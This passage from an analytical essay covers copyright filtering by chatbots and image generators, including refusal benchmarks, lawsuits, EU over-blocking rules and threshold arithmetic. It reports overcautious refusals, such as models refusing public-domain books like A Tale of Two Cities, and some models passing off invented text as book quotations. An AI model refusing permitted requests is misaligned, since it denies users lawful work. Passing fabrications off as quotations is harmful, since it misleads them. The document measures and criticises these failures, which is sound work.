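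$$\text{copyright discrimination ratio}=\frac{R_{\text{copyrighted}}}{R_{\text{public domain}}}$$

A low ratio means that the chatbot recited far less from copyrighted books than from free ones. GPT-4 produced about 775 characters per copyrighted book and 33,034 per free book, for a ratio of 0.023. Llama 2, Meta's chatbot, produced about 697 characters per copyrighted book but only 1,899 per free book, for a ratio of 0.367, about sixteen times GPT-4's. The two chatbots would have seemed about equally good in a test that used only copyrighted books.

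The ratio has weaknesses, though. Public-domain books appear more often in training data, so chatbots can probably recite more of them, and even a chatbot with no safeguards might score below 1. The ratio can also be low for a chatbot that recites very little of anything. Alpaca, a small model, had a slightly better ratio than GPT-4, reciting 3.6 characters per copyrighted book and 158.5 per public-domain book.

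More importantly, the ratio doesn't measure wrongful refusals. Mueller and colleagues also read at least 260 answers from each chatbot for each set of books. GPT-3.5 had the same ratio as GPT-4 but needlessly refused 35–91% of requests for free books, compared with 18–19% for GPT-4. The width of GPT-3.5's range apparently depends on counting refusals that didn't mention copyright. Of the three, Llama 2 had by far the worst ratio but the fewest needless refusals, at 10–12%. GPT-4 sometimes gave the correct publication date of an old book and then stated that the book was still under copyright, so missing or wrong dates don't explain all its mistakes.

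The Llama models and two European ones often made up text and presented it as coming from the book. A test that recorded only refusals would count it as a success if a reader asked for the opening of *Moby Dick* and got an invented one.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SHIELD*, used larger sets of 100 uncopyrighted books and 50 copyrighted ones. They gave eight chatbots two prompts for each book. One asked for the first 100 words, and the other consisted of the first 50 words, which the chatbot could continue. They counted any answer containing a standard phrase such as "I apologize" as a refusal. The table gives the refusal rates for five of the chatbots, averaged over the two prompts.

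| Chatbot | Free books refused | Copyrighted books refused | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 0% | −17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 10% | 6.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 5% | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 49% | 47 |

Claude 3 Haiku refused requests for more copyrighted books than any other model tested, but it refused just as many for books in the public domain. It also refused 81% of the requests for 100 old poems. When Liu and colleagues asked Claude 3 for the first 1,000 words of *A Tale of Two Cities*, it apologised and replied that this would be copying copyrighted material, although Dickens published the novel in 1859. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused requests only for public-domain books.

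GPT-4o did best on average, but it refused to reproduce 98% of the copyrighted books when the prompt asked for the text and none when the prompt supplied the opening. GPT-3.5's results also depended heavily on the wording. Liu and colleagues found that it refused 3.5% of requests for free books, while Mueller and colleagues found at least 35%. The two studies may have tested different versions, but their requests also differed, and asking for an entire chapter sounds much more like copying than asking for 100 words. A false positive rate therefore means little unless the tester also publishes the prompts.

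Liu and colleagues built a safeguard that identifies the book a prompt concerns and checks online whether it is still under copyright. If it is, the system instructs the chatbot to refuse requests for word-for-word text but to answer questions and write summaries as usual. With this safeguard, GPT-4o refused requests for every copyrighted book under both prompts, and a small study of free texts found no additional wrongful refusals. Looking up a title works well when the entire text has one legal status, but it would help less with Winnie-the-Pooh, whose versions have different owners.

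Even for books, the tester has to decide which country's law applies. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, for example, is in the public domain in Britain but still under copyright in the United States. Liu and colleagues put 20 books whose copyright status varies by country in a separate set. GPT-4o refused 80% of direct requests for these books, and GPT-3.5 refused 5%. The tester can't treat either figure as an error rate without first choosing a country.

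Licences also affect which refusals count as mistakes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that chatbots sometimes cited copyright when refusing to repeat text from Wikipedia, and calls these refusals overly cautious. Most of Wikipedia's text is under copyright, but its licence lets anyone copy it under certain conditions. A tester who sorted texts only by whether their copyright had expired would have counted those refusals as correct.

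### Recent tests of image generators

In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues tested newer image generators. The share of prompts refused ranged from zero, for three models that anyone can download and run, to about half, for Amazon's Titan Image G2. The test included no prompts for original characters, so we can't tell from Titan's refusal rate whether its filter would also block an original superhero.

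One result suggests that fame isn't the only thing that triggers these filters. The generators refused prompts for the more popular characters, people and logos only 1.2 times as often as prompts for the less popular ones, although they produced the popular ones 1.7 times as often. But a language model generated the list, so even the less popular entries were well enough known for a model to name.

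Errors by the detector that looked for recognisable characters in the pictures are a further reason for caution. Its published accuracy and F1 score imply that it caught about 86% of the test images that contained the intended character, person or logo. It also reported something recognisable in about 48% of the images that did not. Some of those detections may have been correct, because the detector looked for any character and the labels covered only the intended one. Even so, the generators may have produced fewer recognisable characters than Hoag and colleagues report.

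In October 2026, the start-up VN.ai published a report on 15 generators. Every generator produced protected characters at least once from prompts that didn't name them, and Midjourney v8.1 reproduced Hollywood studios' characters most often. The Russian film site Фильм Про covered the report in *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, which links to an article in the trade publication Deadline.

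The finding about all 15 generators is weaker than it sounds, because one failure in 10,000 prompts would put a generator in that group. The more precise figures concern what VN.ai calls brand safety, which includes putting a famous character in a violent scene. Midjourney did this for 37% of text prompts, and MiniMax H3 for 55% when making videos from an existing image. Those scenes may embarrass a studio, but the percentages don't measure how often the generators copied a character without permission.

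VN.ai sells checks for copyright infringement by generative AI, so it benefits when infringement looks common. Its results may still be right, and Hoag and colleagues also found that every generator they tested readily produced recognisable material. But companies that sell infringement checks, and those that own characters, such as Sony, have little commercial reason to count wrongful blocks, and Фильм Про gives no figure for them.

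That figure would help explain one of VN.ai's more encouraging results. ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.5 improved noticeably after Hollywood studios formally demanded that the infringement stop. ByteDance may have taught the system to recognise the studios' characters, or it may have blocked superheroes altogether. Either change would improve Seedance's score, but blocking all superheroes would also stop people from making their own.

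### A test with matched prompts

A better test would use prompts that share a theme and differ only in the protected detail. The tester starts with a list of protected characters, identifies the theme behind each, and writes four versions of a prompt. The table shows this for the imaginary 2020 vampire film, whose count wears a map of Vienna and a breastplate of church keys.

| Version | Prompt | Correct response |
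|---|---|---|
| Theme only | A vampire in a plain black cape and a steel breastplate welcomes a traveller to his castle | Make the picture |
| Free character | Count Dracula, as Bram Stoker described him, welcomes a traveller to his castle | Make the picture |
| Protected design | A vampire in a black cape lined with a silver map of Vienna and a breastplate of old church keys welcomes a traveller to his castle | Don't reproduce the studio's design |
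| Protected character | The count from the 2020 film, as he appears on screen, welcomes a traveller to his castle | Don't reproduce the studio's design |

The first and third prompts differ only in the costume, so comparing them shows whether the filter reacts to the design or to vampires in general. The second and fourth both refer to a particular character, so comparing them shows whether the filter distinguishes a character that somebody owns from a famous one in the public domain.

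People who know the works and the relevant law should label the prompts before anyone runs them. Prompts they disagree about, such as one for a cape with a map of Prague, should go into a separate group. The tester shouldn't select prompts on the basis that another model refused them, since that would make the false positive rate look higher than it is for ordinary requests. The tester should also run each prompt several times, because Sora sometimes blocked one attempt and allowed another that was nearly identical.

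Someone also has to look at the pictures to catch requests for Dracula that the generator accepted but changed without telling the user. The consistency score that He and colleagues used for cartoon characters would catch only the worst cases. But if the generator responds to the third prompt with a vampire in different armour, the tester should count that as a success.

The following invented results show how many prompts three filters might block in a test of 100 themes, with each version run once. The first filter uses a list of names, the second compares the prompt's embedding with those of protected characters, and the third checks the finished picture. For simplicity, the example assumes that any unblocked request produces what the user asked for.

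| | Name list | Prompt similarity | Picture check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme only, blocked out of 100 | 0 | 35 | 6 |
| Free character, blocked out of 100 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Protected design, blocked out of 100 | 2 | 55 | 75 |
| Protected character, blocked out of 100 | 95 | 90 | 85 |
| **All prompts blocked, out of 400** | 157 | 250 | 176 |
| **False positive rate** | 30% | 52.5% | 8% |
| **Restricted requests caught** | 48.5% | 72.5% | 80% |
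| **Gap in percentage points** | 18.5 | 20 | 72 |

The name list and the picture check block similar numbers of prompts, 157 and 176, but the picture check is much better at blocking the right ones. The name list rarely blocks a protected design that is described without its name, and it blocks most of the famous characters that are free to use. The prompt similarity filter catches more than half of the described designs, but only by also blocking about a third of the plain themes.

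For the six theme-only prompts that the picture check blocked, the filter was right to withhold the picture if the generator had drawn the studio's count without being asked to. In that case, the user's request was still legitimate and should have produced a different vampire, so the operator could fix the problem by redrawing the picture without making the filter less strict. Only the operator can check whether this happened, because outside testers never see the withheld pictures.

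The name list blocked none of the 100 plain themes, but a filter that wrongly blocks 3% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of blocking none in a test this small. At a million such requests a day, that filter would wrongly block 30,000. The four prompts on a theme are also related, because a filter that blocks one prompt about vampires will probably block others. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* handles a similar problem by resampling whole groups of related items. Here, the tester would draw 100 themes at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap using all four prompts for each theme drawn. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the results shows how much the gap depends on the choice of themes.

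The test also gives free characters and plain themes equal weight, but real users may not request them equally often. Suppose 95% of an operator's legitimate requests are for plain themes and 5% name a free character. The name list would then wrongly block 3% of legitimate requests, the picture check about 6% and the prompt similarity filter about 37%. The name list now has the lowest false positive rate of the three, although it still misses nearly every protected design that a user describes without a name. An operator could find the right weights by having reviewers sort a random sample of real requests, including ones the filter allowed.

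## What the law asks of filters

An operator who has measured both kinds of error still has to decide how many of each to accept. Copyright law gives operators a reason to over-block, because a film studio can sue over a missed copy, while almost nobody sues over a wrongful refusal. In 2019 the European Union adopted limits on over-blocking for platforms where people upload their own material, but those limits mostly don't cover what an AI system generates.

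### What each error costs

In the United States, an owner who registered a work in time can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. A court may award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The award depends on the number of works, not the number of copies, so the operator of a generator who wilfully copied from 100 films could owe up to $15 million, however many pictures the generator made.

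Someone whose generator refuses to draw Dracula loses part of a monthly subscription at most. The terms of service usually let the company refuse, and the First Amendment doesn't bind private companies. American law gives some protection to people who post things online. If a studio gets a video taken off YouTube, the uploader can send a counter-notice, and can sue if the studio knowingly misrepresented the video as infringing. Neither remedy helps with a refused prompt, because there is no takedown notice or posted video.

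A company has some commercial reason to avoid wrongful refusals, because annoyed customers can switch to another generator. But that reason is weaker if all the good generators belong to companies that fear the same lawsuits.

### The lawsuits over outputs

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, Warner Bros. Discovery sued it that September, and the federal court in Los Angeles has combined the cases. Most earlier suits against AI developers were about training. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) noted that the studios concentrated on what users generate, although they also alleged unauthorised copying for training. These suits put more direct pressure on filters, because a filter can stop an output but can't undo training.

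Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* accuses Midjourney of copying their characters itself and of being responsible for its users' copying. The studios argue that a company able to block nudity and violence could block their characters too. Warner Bros. Discovery added that the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle" produced Superman, Batman and the Flash. This is indirect anchoring, as when a prompt for a plumber produces Mario. Midjourney could address that complaint by generating other superheroes, but refusing all superhero battles would be easier and would satisfy the studio just as well.

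Midjourney relies on fair use. It also replied that people have legitimate reasons to make pictures of popular characters, such as fan art, social commentary and criticism. Users' interests have rarely been raised in these cases, and Midjourney had its own reasons for raising them.

No court has yet decided whether Midjourney's outputs infringe. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a plan requiring Midjourney to copy all the image and video data behind its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage that the studios' lawyers control. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) adds that the company's July motion against the claim of contributory infringement (responsibility for copying by others) was still pending.

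That motion relies on the Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose subscribers pirated music. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, contributory liability now requires intent, which a copyright owner can show only by proving that the defendant actively induced infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. An image generator has plenty of lawful uses, so the studios have to argue inducement. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports their reply that *Cox* still allows claims for intentionally promoting infringement. A New York judge has been strict in the newspapers' cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, refusing in August to let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* add new contributory claims against Microsoft, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the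 World's *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

If Midjourney wins its motion, it will still face the claim that it copies the characters itself, which doesn't require intent. But American courts do ask whose conduct caused the copy. It seems plausible that a user who describes Mario's cap, moustache and overalls caused it, but not that a user who typed "videogame, plumber" did. *Cox* therefore leaves a company most exposed to liability where its model added protected expression that the user didn't request.

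Courts in Munich and London also heard claims about outputs, but only the Munich court decided whether the outputs infringed copyright. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that both the outputs and the lyrics memorised in the models infringed copyright. It held OpenAI responsible rather than the users, who had typed only simple requests for the lyrics. The judgment was not final. It fits easily with the distinction between ideas and expression, because OpenAI could comply by withholding lyrics it has no licence for, and ChatGPT could still explain what the songs are about.

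In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London never decided whether the model's outputs infringed copyright, because Getty dropped that claim during the trial after Stability blocked the prompts it had complained about. Nobody in court therefore had any reason to ask what else people might have used those prompts for. In November 2025, the court ruled that the model itself was not an infringing copy because it didn't store Getty's photographs. It did find trade mark infringement in a small number of pictures from old versions of the model, which had reproduced Getty's watermarks.

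### The rightsholders' case for stronger filters

Copyright owners argue first from the AI company's control. The company chose the training data, can inspect every prompt and output, and earns money from them. A studio sees an output only after somebody posts it, when other people may already have saved it. Owners conclude that the company can prevent infringement at far lower cost than the studio can pursue it. They add that copyright law has never required them to ask each newcomer individually to stop.

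The scale of copying has also changed. Removing infringing copies one at a time may have been tolerable when each took days to make, but it can't keep up with copies that cost pennies. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Within about a week, the Motion Picture Association wrote to ByteDance that social media were "replete" with Seedance videos copying its members' characters, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). In a letter included in *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, from the Office of Senator Blackburn, two US senators repeated one creator's claim that Seedance had made a near-exact copy of the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents. They also mentioned a rewritten ending to *Stranger Things*.

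Owners can also show that narrow filters fail. The image generators that Hoag and colleagues tested rarely refused a prompt that described a character without naming it, and a filter that blocked only near-identical matches would miss Mario in a new pose.

The harm from letting a protected character through is also harder to undo than the harm from blocking an idea. A user who can't get a vampire from one generator can try another, or write the scene by hand. If a generator puts a children's character in a racist or violent video, nobody can recall it. CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) quotes Lemley, who expected many of Sora's cartoon videos to infringe and saw a problem for any company that lost control of what its characters did and said. Free copies also undercut licensing. Disney had agreed to license its characters for Sora, but a company has little reason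 to pay for a character its users can already generate. Illustrators and small publishers are worse off because they can't afford to sue and depend on what the generator's owner does voluntarily.

I find most of this persuasive about protected characters, but very little of it supports blocking Dracula. The arguments about control, scale and licensing all concern material that somebody owns, and the failure of name lists is a reason to check the picture instead of banning more words. Only the argument from unequal harm supports blocking doubtful cases, and it depends on wrongful refusals doing little harm, which nobody has measured across millions of users. Owners sometimes claim too much, as Conan Doyle's estate did when it tried to keep all of Sherlock Holmes under copyright, so a filter built to their wishes could block material that the law leaves free.

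### What ByteDance and the studios agreed

In February 2026 the Motion Picture Association sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company. On 17 August the association and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding about Seedance and the image model Seedream. The memorandum applies wherever people use those models, including TikTok, the video editor CapCut and the Dreamina app, according to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026).

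Neither side has published a list of what the models must refuse. TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* noted the lack of specific details. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* pointed out that outsiders therefore can't assess the safeguards and that ByteDance could quietly loosen them. It also said the pact answers the complaint about outputs much more than the one about training.

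ByteDance's posts to CapCut users roughly describe the system. According to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026), from April, the company blocks prompts and source material that break its rules and reviews the result before the user sees it. At first it also stopped users from making videos out of images or videos containing real faces. In CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026), published about two weeks before the agreement, the company promises technology to block "the unauthorized generation of intellectual property", along with monitoring, in-app reporting and work with rightsholders.

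That phrase clearly covers a studio's character drawn without a licence, but a user can't tell from it whether the filter will allow a parody, Stoker's Dracula or a new superhero. Neither ByteDance's posts nor the public statements about the agreement include a promise to keep lawful uses available, a limit on wrongful refusals or a way to appeal them. The memorandum itself may contain such terms. But the Motion Picture Association's *Fostering Responsible Innovation* mentions only that the association continues to monitor for infringement, and neither side has announced any monitoring of wrongful blocks.

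### European limits on over-blocking

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large upload platforms, such as YouTube, liable for what their users post. A platform without a licence can avoid liability only if it has made its best efforts to get one, keep out works that owners have identified, and remove infringing uploads after a notice. In practice, a large platform needs automatic filters to do this.

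Article 17(7) bars platforms and copyright owners from cooperating in a way that stops users from posting material that doesn't infringe. Users must also be able to rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche.

Poland asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to strike down the filtering duties as a violation of free expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court dismissed the case but interpreted Article 17 strictly. A filter that can't adequately tell lawful from unlawful content, and so might block lawful uploads, is incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms must make their best efforts to prevent infringement, but Article 17(7) requires them to achieve a specific result, which is that lawful uploads aren't blocked. A platform also can't be required to block material if it would need to make an independent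 legal assessment to know whether the material was unlawful. In *Copyright, Freedom of Expression and the World Cup*, Hugenholtz (2026) thinks Article 17 survived "just barely".

The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, had gone further by discussing error rates. In his view, platforms shouldn't use current technology to filter a type of work if it produces a significant rate of false positives for that type. His opinion doesn't bind anyone, and he named no figure. Of the invented filters in the previous section, his test would surely rule out the one that compared prompts and blocked more than half of the legitimate requests, while the picture check's 8% would be open to argument.

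Germany turned the principle into numbers. Under its 2021 law on upload platforms, a platform has to presume that a user's upload is lawful if it meets three conditions:

- It contains less than half of anyone else's work.
- It combines the borrowed part with other content.
- The borrowed part is a "minor use", or the user has marked the upload as legally permitted.

A minor use must also have no commercial purpose, or earn only insignificant income, and stay within these limits:

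| Type of work | Most that counts as a minor use |
|---|---|
| Text | 160 characters |
| Film or other moving images | 15 seconds |
| Sound recording | 15 seconds |
| Photograph or other picture | 125 kilobytes |

The limit of half the work doesn't apply to pictures, so a user may include a whole one. Suppose someone puts 150 characters of a 280-character poem into a home-made video. The extract is short enough, but it is more than half of the poem, so the presumption doesn't apply. The quotation may still be lawful, since exceeding a limit doesn't prove infringement. Where the presumption does apply, the owner can rebut it, but the upload normally stays online until the platform has decided the owner's complaint.

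Software can easily check these limits because they measure only how much is taken, but that makes them a poor guide to the difference between an idea and its expression. Mueller and colleagues could use the 160-character limit in their test of chatbots because they were looking for word-for-word text. An eight-second AI video of Mario in a new scene copies the character even if it contains no footage from an existing film. File size is also a poor guide for pictures, because a 125-kilobyte file can show every detail that matters in a cartoon character.

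### Whether the European rules reach AI outputs

Article 17 and the German presumption mostly do not apply to chatbots. Both cover services whose main purpose is to store large amounts of material that users upload and to give the public access to it. A chatbot's answer to one person is neither an upload nor public.

The result is odd for a company like ByteDance, which runs both TikTok and Seedance. Suppose a German user films a short parody of a superhero film and posts it on TikTok. Article 17(7) protects the upload, and the presumption may keep it online while the studio complains. If the user instead asks Seedance to generate the same parody and the filter blocks the request, neither rule applies because there is no upload. If Seedance makes the video, the rules apply once the user posts it.

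The reasoning in *Poland* could still matter indirectly to AI companies. If a court or a new law required them to filter their outputs, they could argue that the same limit applied. A company that filters by choice, or under a private agreement with studios, is in a different position, because the Court was reviewing a duty that EU law imposed.

It is also unsettled which exceptions AI users could rely on. In April 2026 the Court of Justice interpreted pastiche broadly in a dispute over a one-second sample from the band Kraftwerk. Hugenholtz explains that pastiche covers creations that engage in a recognisable artistic dialogue with an earlier work, including by openly imitating its style. He leaves open whether such exceptions should benefit people who generate their works with AI or only "real" human creators. Even if AI users do benefit, a filter that checks only the prompt will often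 be unable to distinguish a pastiche from a plain copy.

### The copyright chapter of the EU's AI code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers outputs. The second draft, from December 2024, would have committed signatories to using best efforts to avoid "overfitting", so that systems built on their models would not produce infringing output "identical or recognizably similar" to works used in training.

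De Cock, a lobbyist for technology companies and non-profits, argued in *From Upload to Output Filters* (2025) that the measure should be deleted. She objected that overfitting is a vague term for a technical property that can be legitimate, for example when a company trains a model to repeat its own manuals. She also objected that copyright law contains no "recognizably similar" standard, and that using one could lead companies to block anything "in the style of" an artist. In her view, filters can't recognise a parody or a critique because they act before anyone knows how the user will use the output. She added that most outputs are private, so filtering them amounts to policing private thought experiments, while existing rules already apply to anything a user shares.

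The final code, published in July 2025, has a copyright chapter with five measures. Signatories commit to:

- adopt a copyright policy
- crawl only content that they can access lawfully
- respect owners' machine-readable objections to the use of their works
- reduce the risk of infringing outputs
- name a contact for rightsholders and let them complain.

The code's signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn against such uses in the documentation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

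The new wording addresses De Cock's complaints about vagueness. It drops overfitting and recognisable similarity, and it refers to copyright law, which doesn't protect style or themes. A company that blocks every school for wizards can't claim that the code required it to. The word "proportionate" also gives a company some grounds for rejecting a filter that blocks many lawful requests.

Her main demand failed, because the code still calls for safeguards on outputs, and those safeguards can't detect how somebody will use a picture. Her argument about privacy is also somewhat weaker since the Munich court held OpenAI itself responsible for lyrics that ChatGPT gave to individual users. But she was right that upload platforms have a duty to keep lawful material available and that AI companies have no similar duty. The final code didn't add one. Signatories have to accept complaints from rightsholders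 about infringement, but not from users whose lawful requests they refuse.

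## Setting the threshold and correcting wrong blocks

Neither American law nor the EU's code gives most users whose requests are refused a way to complain, so the operator of an AI system largely decides alone how strict its filter should be. That decision depends on how common restricted requests are, how much harm each kind of error does, and how easily the operator can undo a mistake.

### How many blocks are right

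In an invented example, a generator receives a million requests, and 1% of them seek restricted expression. A filter catches 95% of those 10,000 requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the other 990,000. That makes 9,500 correct blocks and 49,500 wrong ones, so only about 16% of its blocks are correct. Most blocks are wrong even though the filter is 95% accurate on each group, because legitimate requests outnumber restricted ones by 99 to 1.

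In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that seek restricted expression, $t$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ its false positive rate, then

$$\text{share of blocks that are right}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Lowering the false positive rate to 0.5% leaves 4,950 wrong blocks and raises the share of blocks that are correct to 66%. If the filter instead caught every restricted request but still wrongly blocked 5% of the rest, that share would rise only to 17%.

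*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) notes that deployed classifiers often need a false positive rate below 1%, and shows that overall accuracy is a poor guide to performance at such rates. Language models detected unsafe content more accurately overall when they reasoned before classifying a text, but at very low false positive rates they caught more of it when they answered without reasoning. A designer should therefore compare filters at the false positive rate they intend to use.

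The share of blocks that are right also depends on how many requests seek protected characters. If 40% of the million requests did, as might have happened in Sora's first week, the original filter would make 380,000 right blocks and 30,000 wrong ones, so 93% of its blocks would be right. If an operator chose the settings that week and kept them after such requests became rare, most of the filter's blocks would then be wrong.

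### When a block is worth its cost

A filter whose blocks are usually wrong can still be worth having if a miss does much more damage than a wrong block. Let $p$ be the probability that a request would lead to a violation, $C_f$ the cost of a wrong block and $C_m$ the cost of a miss. Blocking the request has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_f$, because the block is wrong with probability $1-p$. Allowing it has an expected cost of $pC_m$. Blocking is cheaper when

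$$pC_m>(1-p)C_f \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) proves the same rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill, and shows that only the ratio between the harms of the two possible errors matters.

| Cost of a miss, if a wrong block costs 1 | Block when the probability of a violation exceeds |
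|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A copied cartoon mostly costs its owner money, which a court can order somebody to repay, so a ratio of 20 might be reasonable. Nobody can compensate the victims of a biological weapon, so if one miss could kill thousands of people, a ratio of a million isn't absurd. Anthropic's constitution implies roughly that ratio when it allows Claude to decline a request even if only one user in a million is dangerous.

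Such a low threshold doesn't justify refusing every question about pathogens, because $p$, the probability that the particular answer would help somebody do harm, is close to zero for most of them. Wrong blocks also vary in seriousness, and blocking a safety warning is worse than blocking a cartoon.

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a wrong block, the filter from the first example is better than no filter. Counting each wrong block as 1 unit of harm, 10,000 misses without a filter would total 200,000. The filter makes 500 misses and 49,500 wrong blocks, for a total of 59,500. But the rule applies to each request separately, and a filter that reduces total harm can still wrongly block many requests. Suppose 20,000 of the blocked requests name a public-domain character and only 200 of them would have produced protected expression. That is 1%, well below the threshold of 4.8%. Allowing the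 whole group would add 200 misses and remove 19,800 wrong blocks, reducing the total to 43,700.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) uses a similar sum to compare language models as moderators. By this measure, Qwen2.5-32B did best under most conditions. OLMo-2-7B did better when harmful content made up 5% or less of the total, and Gemma-2-9B did better only when harmful content was common and missing it was heavily penalized.

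The rule also requires scores that work as probabilities. If a filter scores a thousand requests at 5%, about 50 of them should be violations. *Safety-Flag* brought every model closer to this with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The correction changed none of the models' verdicts, but it could change many at a threshold as low as 4.8%, so an operator should correct the scores before choosing a threshold.

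Measured refusal rates can show how much worse a harmful answer must be than a wrong refusal for a safeguard to be worthwhile. *The Uncontrolled Variable* found that attaching a blank image raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful by 51 percentage points, and lowered its rate of harmful answers by 18 points. If 1% of prompts are harmful and the rest only sound harmful, the image causes 5,049 wrong refusals per 10,000 prompts and prevents 18 harmful answers. It is then worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 280 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If 10% of prompts are harmful, a ratio of about 26 is enough.

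A weakness of the rule is that it depends on someone's estimate of how much harm each kind of error does. A company sees its own legal risk clearly but bears only a small part of the harm a wrong block does to the user. Suppose a miss does 20 units of harm and a wrong block does 5, so the right threshold is 20%. A company that counts the wrong block as 1 will set the threshold at 4.8% and think it is following the rule. Publishing the ratio of the two harms wouldn't make it correct, but it would give critics a specific number to dispute.

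### Stock elements as evidence

An operator still has to estimate $p$, and that is where stock elements cause trouble. A likelihood ratio measures how much a feature should change the estimate:

$$LR=\frac{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{restricted})}{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{lawful})}$$

The new odds of a violation are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of a feature's frequency in restricted works to its frequency in lawful works. A feature that is equally common in both has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A court gets the same result by setting the feature aside.

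Suppose a generator makes a million videos, and 1,000 of them copy the count from the imaginary 2020 vampire film. Another 99,900 show vampires without copying him. In both groups, 90% of the vampires have a black cape, 90% have fangs and 90% live in a castle, and these features occur independently. The breastplate of church keys appears in 800 of the copies and, by coincidence, in 10 lawful videos.

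| What the filter has noticed | Copies | Lawful videos | Chance that the video is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| A vampire | 1,000 | 99,900 | 1% |
| A vampire with a cape | 900 | 89,910 | 1% |
| A vampire with a cape, fangs and a castle | 729 | 72,827 | 1% |
| A vampire with the breastplate of keys | 800 | 10 | 99% |

A vampire in a video is evidence of copying, because every copy of this film has one. Once we know a video has a vampire, the stock elements add no further evidence, while the keys make copying almost certain. Among vampire videos without the keys, 200 are copies and 99,890 are lawful, so the chance of copying drops to 0.2%.

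A careless filter wrongly compares the copies with all lawful videos instead of with other vampire videos. Assume for simplicity that only vampires have these three features. The cape, the fangs and the castle then each appear in 90% of copies and 9% of lawful videos, a ratio of 10. The filter multiplies the three ratios to get 1,000, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into a roughly 50% chance of copying, although the true figure is 1%. With a threshold of 4.8%, it blocks 72,827 lawful videos to stop 729 copies.

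Each of the three ratios is correct on its own, but multiplying them is a mistake because they all reflect the same fact, that the video shows a vampire. Multiplying is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the true answer is known, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) explains for checking scientific claims. Capes, fangs and castles aren't independent across all lawful videos, because they tend to appear together.

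Few filters explicitly multiply likelihood ratios, but an embedding comparison can have much the same effect when many features common to a genre raise the same score. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) found a similar error in safety filters, which rejected harmless text because it superficially resembled harmful text. In the earlier mystery-story example, mentioning poison had a likelihood ratio of about 5. A safety filter should count that ratio once, and count the sherry and the inheritance as further evidence only if they are more common among poisoners than among novelists who write about poison.

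Treating features separately can also make an estimate too low. In the remake built from forty familiar scenes, each scene has a ratio near 1, but their unusual order has a very high ratio.

### Responses short of refusal

Near the threshold, blocking and allowing have almost the same expected cost, so an inexpensive third option can easily be better than both.

A clarifying question is useful when a request has two plausible meanings. An image generator asked for Winnie-the-Pooh could ask whether the user wants the bear from the 1926 book, then check the picture against Disney's design. A user who lies gains little, because the check still applies. A chatbot asked about poison has less to check. If every novelist says the information is for a novel, and half the poisoners say the same, that answer only halves the odds that the user is a poisoner.

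An operator can also offer a close alternative to what it blocked, such as the same vampire in different armour. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims*, reports a similar option for music, which lets creators outside the European Economic Area replace a claimed song with a three-minute AI instrumental. That is a fair solution for background music in a cookery lesson but useless to a singer whose video is the song. Users should remain free to dispute the block even if they accept a substitute, because accepting one doesn't mean the filter was right.

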